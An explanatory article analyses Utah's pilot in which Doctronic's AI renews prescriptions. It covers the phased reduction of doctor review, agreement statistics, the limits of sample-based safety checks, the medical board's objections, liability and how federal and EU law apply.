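The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. Despite the word "draft", all three parties signed it in October 2025.

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
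3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. A chatbot asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a doctor.

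The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and those the AI does not clear can have a free video visit, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list still includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, and patients need blood tests to take either safely.

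### When the doctors step back

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One keeps a human in the loop. From Phase Two, the system acts alone unless it defers a case, and the doctors audit its decisions.

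Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a newsletter article, both apply it to each class of drug. The signed agreement applies it to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drug they take. The listed drugs fall into nine classes, so a count of 250 for each class would have required nine times as much advance review.

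The difference matters most for less common drugs. If 1 patient in 200 renews a particular drug, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients will ask for it. The system could then start renewing that drug on its own before a doctor had checked a single case.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach to move to the next phase. The state's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews mental-health medicines, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system that doctors would disagree with 3.6% of the time could still pass the first stage by luck, with a probability of about 5%.

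Review in Phase Two may be weaker than the agreement promises. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. For 1,000 patients, that sample would be 100, fewer than in Phase One. The state can amend the plan in writing.

### The first nine months

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after its launch. In May, the state had published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons including complications and a need for new lab tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

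Two figures for doctors' agreement with the AI's recommendations have circulated, 91% and 97%, and both are correct. Out of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor agreed with 91 and wanted more information on 9. A second doctor reviewed those 9 and agreed with the AI on about 6. The 97% figure counts every renewal where at least one of the two doctors agreed.

The second figure could not be lower than 91%, because no second doctor looked at the 91 that the first had approved. If second doctors had checked those too, and had been as strict as the first, they would have wanted more information on about 6, leaving about 85 of the 100 approved by both doctors. For a decision about removing review, 91% is the fairest of the three figures, since it describes what one ordinary reviewer does.

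All these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Automation bias may also have made them more willing to agree with the AI. However, a request for more information does not mean the renewal was wrong.

Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but it would also change the system after doctors had tested it. The agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after such a change. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns more generally that vendors can make large changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

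On 22 October 2026, KUER, a Utah radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures covering the period up to September. According to Nonalgorithmic, they showed that patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That is far below the 72% in the May results, probably because the two figures have different denominators. Some requests presumably end before the AI makes any recommendation, for instance because the drug is not on the list.

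Reviewers also flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both doctors disagreed with the AI. That would be just over 2% of 600 completed renewals, or less if the doctors also reviewed other requests. The company reports no adverse events. The Office said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update about three months after the launch, that the company had rated the disagreements it reported as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state, and their assessment of the 13 renewals will be more informative than either agreement rate.

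### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that the reviewers had found no serious errors at all. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
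|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But 250 clean cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that makes one serious error per 100 renewals. That number is enough to expose a plainly bad system, which is a sensible purpose for a first phase.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error and that later patients will resemble the early ones. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the limits double, to 2.4% after 250 cases and 0.6% after 1,000. People who try a new chatbot in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later, and the Office acknowledges in its memorandum that it does not know how the users differ from other patients.

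Rare harms can easily go undetected in both phases. A dangerous combination of drugs that turns up in 1 renewal in 5,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 1,250 cases. In Phase Three, if the service handled 2,000 renewals a month and doctors read 5% of them, they would still come across such a case only about once in four years.

Doctors' reviews miss slow side effects for another reason. A water tablet can upset the salts in a patient's blood over several weeks, so a doctor who checks the renewal on the day will see nothing wrong. Checking more renewals would not help, because someone has to find out how the patient is doing months later. The agreement obliges Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital where the staff do not know about the company. To detect such harm, the state would have to follow patients'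 hospital admissions and compare them with those of similar people who renew in the usual way.

There was little pre-launch evidence to add to these samples. In its application, the company cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for three years.

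### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop at once. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in its letter that it had learned of the pilot only after it launched. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

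The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. This is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it has no bearing on the board's main concern, Phases Two and Three, when that doctor will be gone. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

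In practice, renewals often get less reassessment than the board describes, which weakens its argument. Doctors often approve them from a queue without speaking to the patient, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A fair test would compare the AI with current practice.

But doctors also use expired prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. A patient who renews in minutes may skip the visit at which a doctor would have found high blood pressure, and no study of individual renewals would measure that effect.

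### Missed doses and missing records

The state's main argument is that waiting harms patients. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI takes minutes.

But those deaths have many causes, including cost and forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of them to difficulty in getting the prescription, and that figure includes people who cannot afford the drug. In its three-month update, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of its measurements of benefit for later phases. The benefit is plausible, especially for someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but the state has yet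 to show how many of Doctronic's users are in that position.

The memorandum mainly concerns whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that their kidneys have since got worse. The Office considered three options:

- **A:** renew only if the company can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
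- **B:** recommend both to the patient, but let them decline and record the reason.
- **C:** change nothing.

The Office noted that A would limit access for people without a regular doctor, but it chose B for three other reasons. It argued that A would add little safety, since the riskiest drugs were already off the list and doctors were reviewing every renewal. It also thought that B would give the AI about as much information as many conventional renewals rely on, and that the pilot's data would probably be worth the remaining risk. But doctors will stop approving every renewal in advance when Phase One ends, so their review can't justify a rule meant to last into Phase Three.

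The claim that the riskiest drugs were already off the list is also doubtful, because the Office asked in the same memorandum for new safeguards on drugs still on it. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before every renewal and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

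In an August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues criticised the same gap. They found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

That is true of a rule such as "refer the patient if kidney function is low". But a rule can also require the result and refer the patient if it is missing, as the Office proposed for the blood thinners, so that missing results are noticed. Doing the same for every listed drug that needs a blood test would be sensible, although more patients would then have to see a doctor.

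### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, an injured patient knows whom to complain about and whom to sue. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal divides responsibility for such a mistake among the company, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

The agreement puts a doctor's name on the renewal, but the state promises not to discipline doctors for serving as the named prescriber while relying on the AI, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. From Phase Two onwards, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not seen it when it took effect. The agreement also exempts the company from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Without that record, the next doctor may find it harder to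 work out what went wrong.

*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reports that patients keep their right to sue and that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI. However, the Office found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May it proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. In August, an article by Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

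A doctor's signature would not necessarily solve this, because someone who signs hundreds of renewals without reading them can't prevent the harm, even if they take the blame for it. It would be simpler to make the company liable for a wrong renewal as if it were the prescriber. Patients would then have one party to pursue, and the company would have a reason to look for the errors that the samples miss.

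### Waivers and federal law

Utah's AI office, set up in 2024, can suspend state rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. Doctronic's waiver protects it from penalties for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to its agreement with the state. The waiver's initial term is 12 months from October 2025. It can be extended once by up to 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

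The state cannot waive federal law, which also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and doctor at the University of Utah, says an AI prescriber is a medical device, which the FDA regulates. He told KUER, in *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, that neither the federal nor the state checks are being used. Federal law exempts some software that advises a health professional who can check its reasoning. That exemption is hard to apply once the professional is removed, so the later phases have a weaker legal basis than the first.

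Doctronic regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That is not the same as clearing the service, and no federal regulator has publicly vouched for it. The makers of insulin pumps and of Sedasys, by contrast, had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell their machines.

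Lawmakers may eventually replace the waivers with permanent rules. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let an AI prescribe if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also favours licensing, with standards as demanding as those for human doctors.

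Utah has since expanded its pilots beyond renewals. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne (Lund, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, 2026). Doctors must still review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because the patient has no record of tolerating the drug. One of the main complaints about the Doctronic pilot was that it began with no plan for independent evaluation, and the state has brought in outside evaluators for its new pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

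### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy.

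Software that decides on treatment would normally count as high-risk, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A service like Doctronic's might therefore comply in Phase Three if trained staff could watch it, cancel a renewal and shut it down. Reviewing a monthly sample would probably not be enough on its own, because nobody would oversee the system while it ran.

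The EU has also postponed these rules. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A company running the pilot in Europe would need a qualified professional, such as a doctor, to sign the prescriptions, even if it satisfied every part of Article 14 of the AI Act. The EU's older medicines directive defines a prescription as one issued by such a professional, and national laws decide who qualifies.
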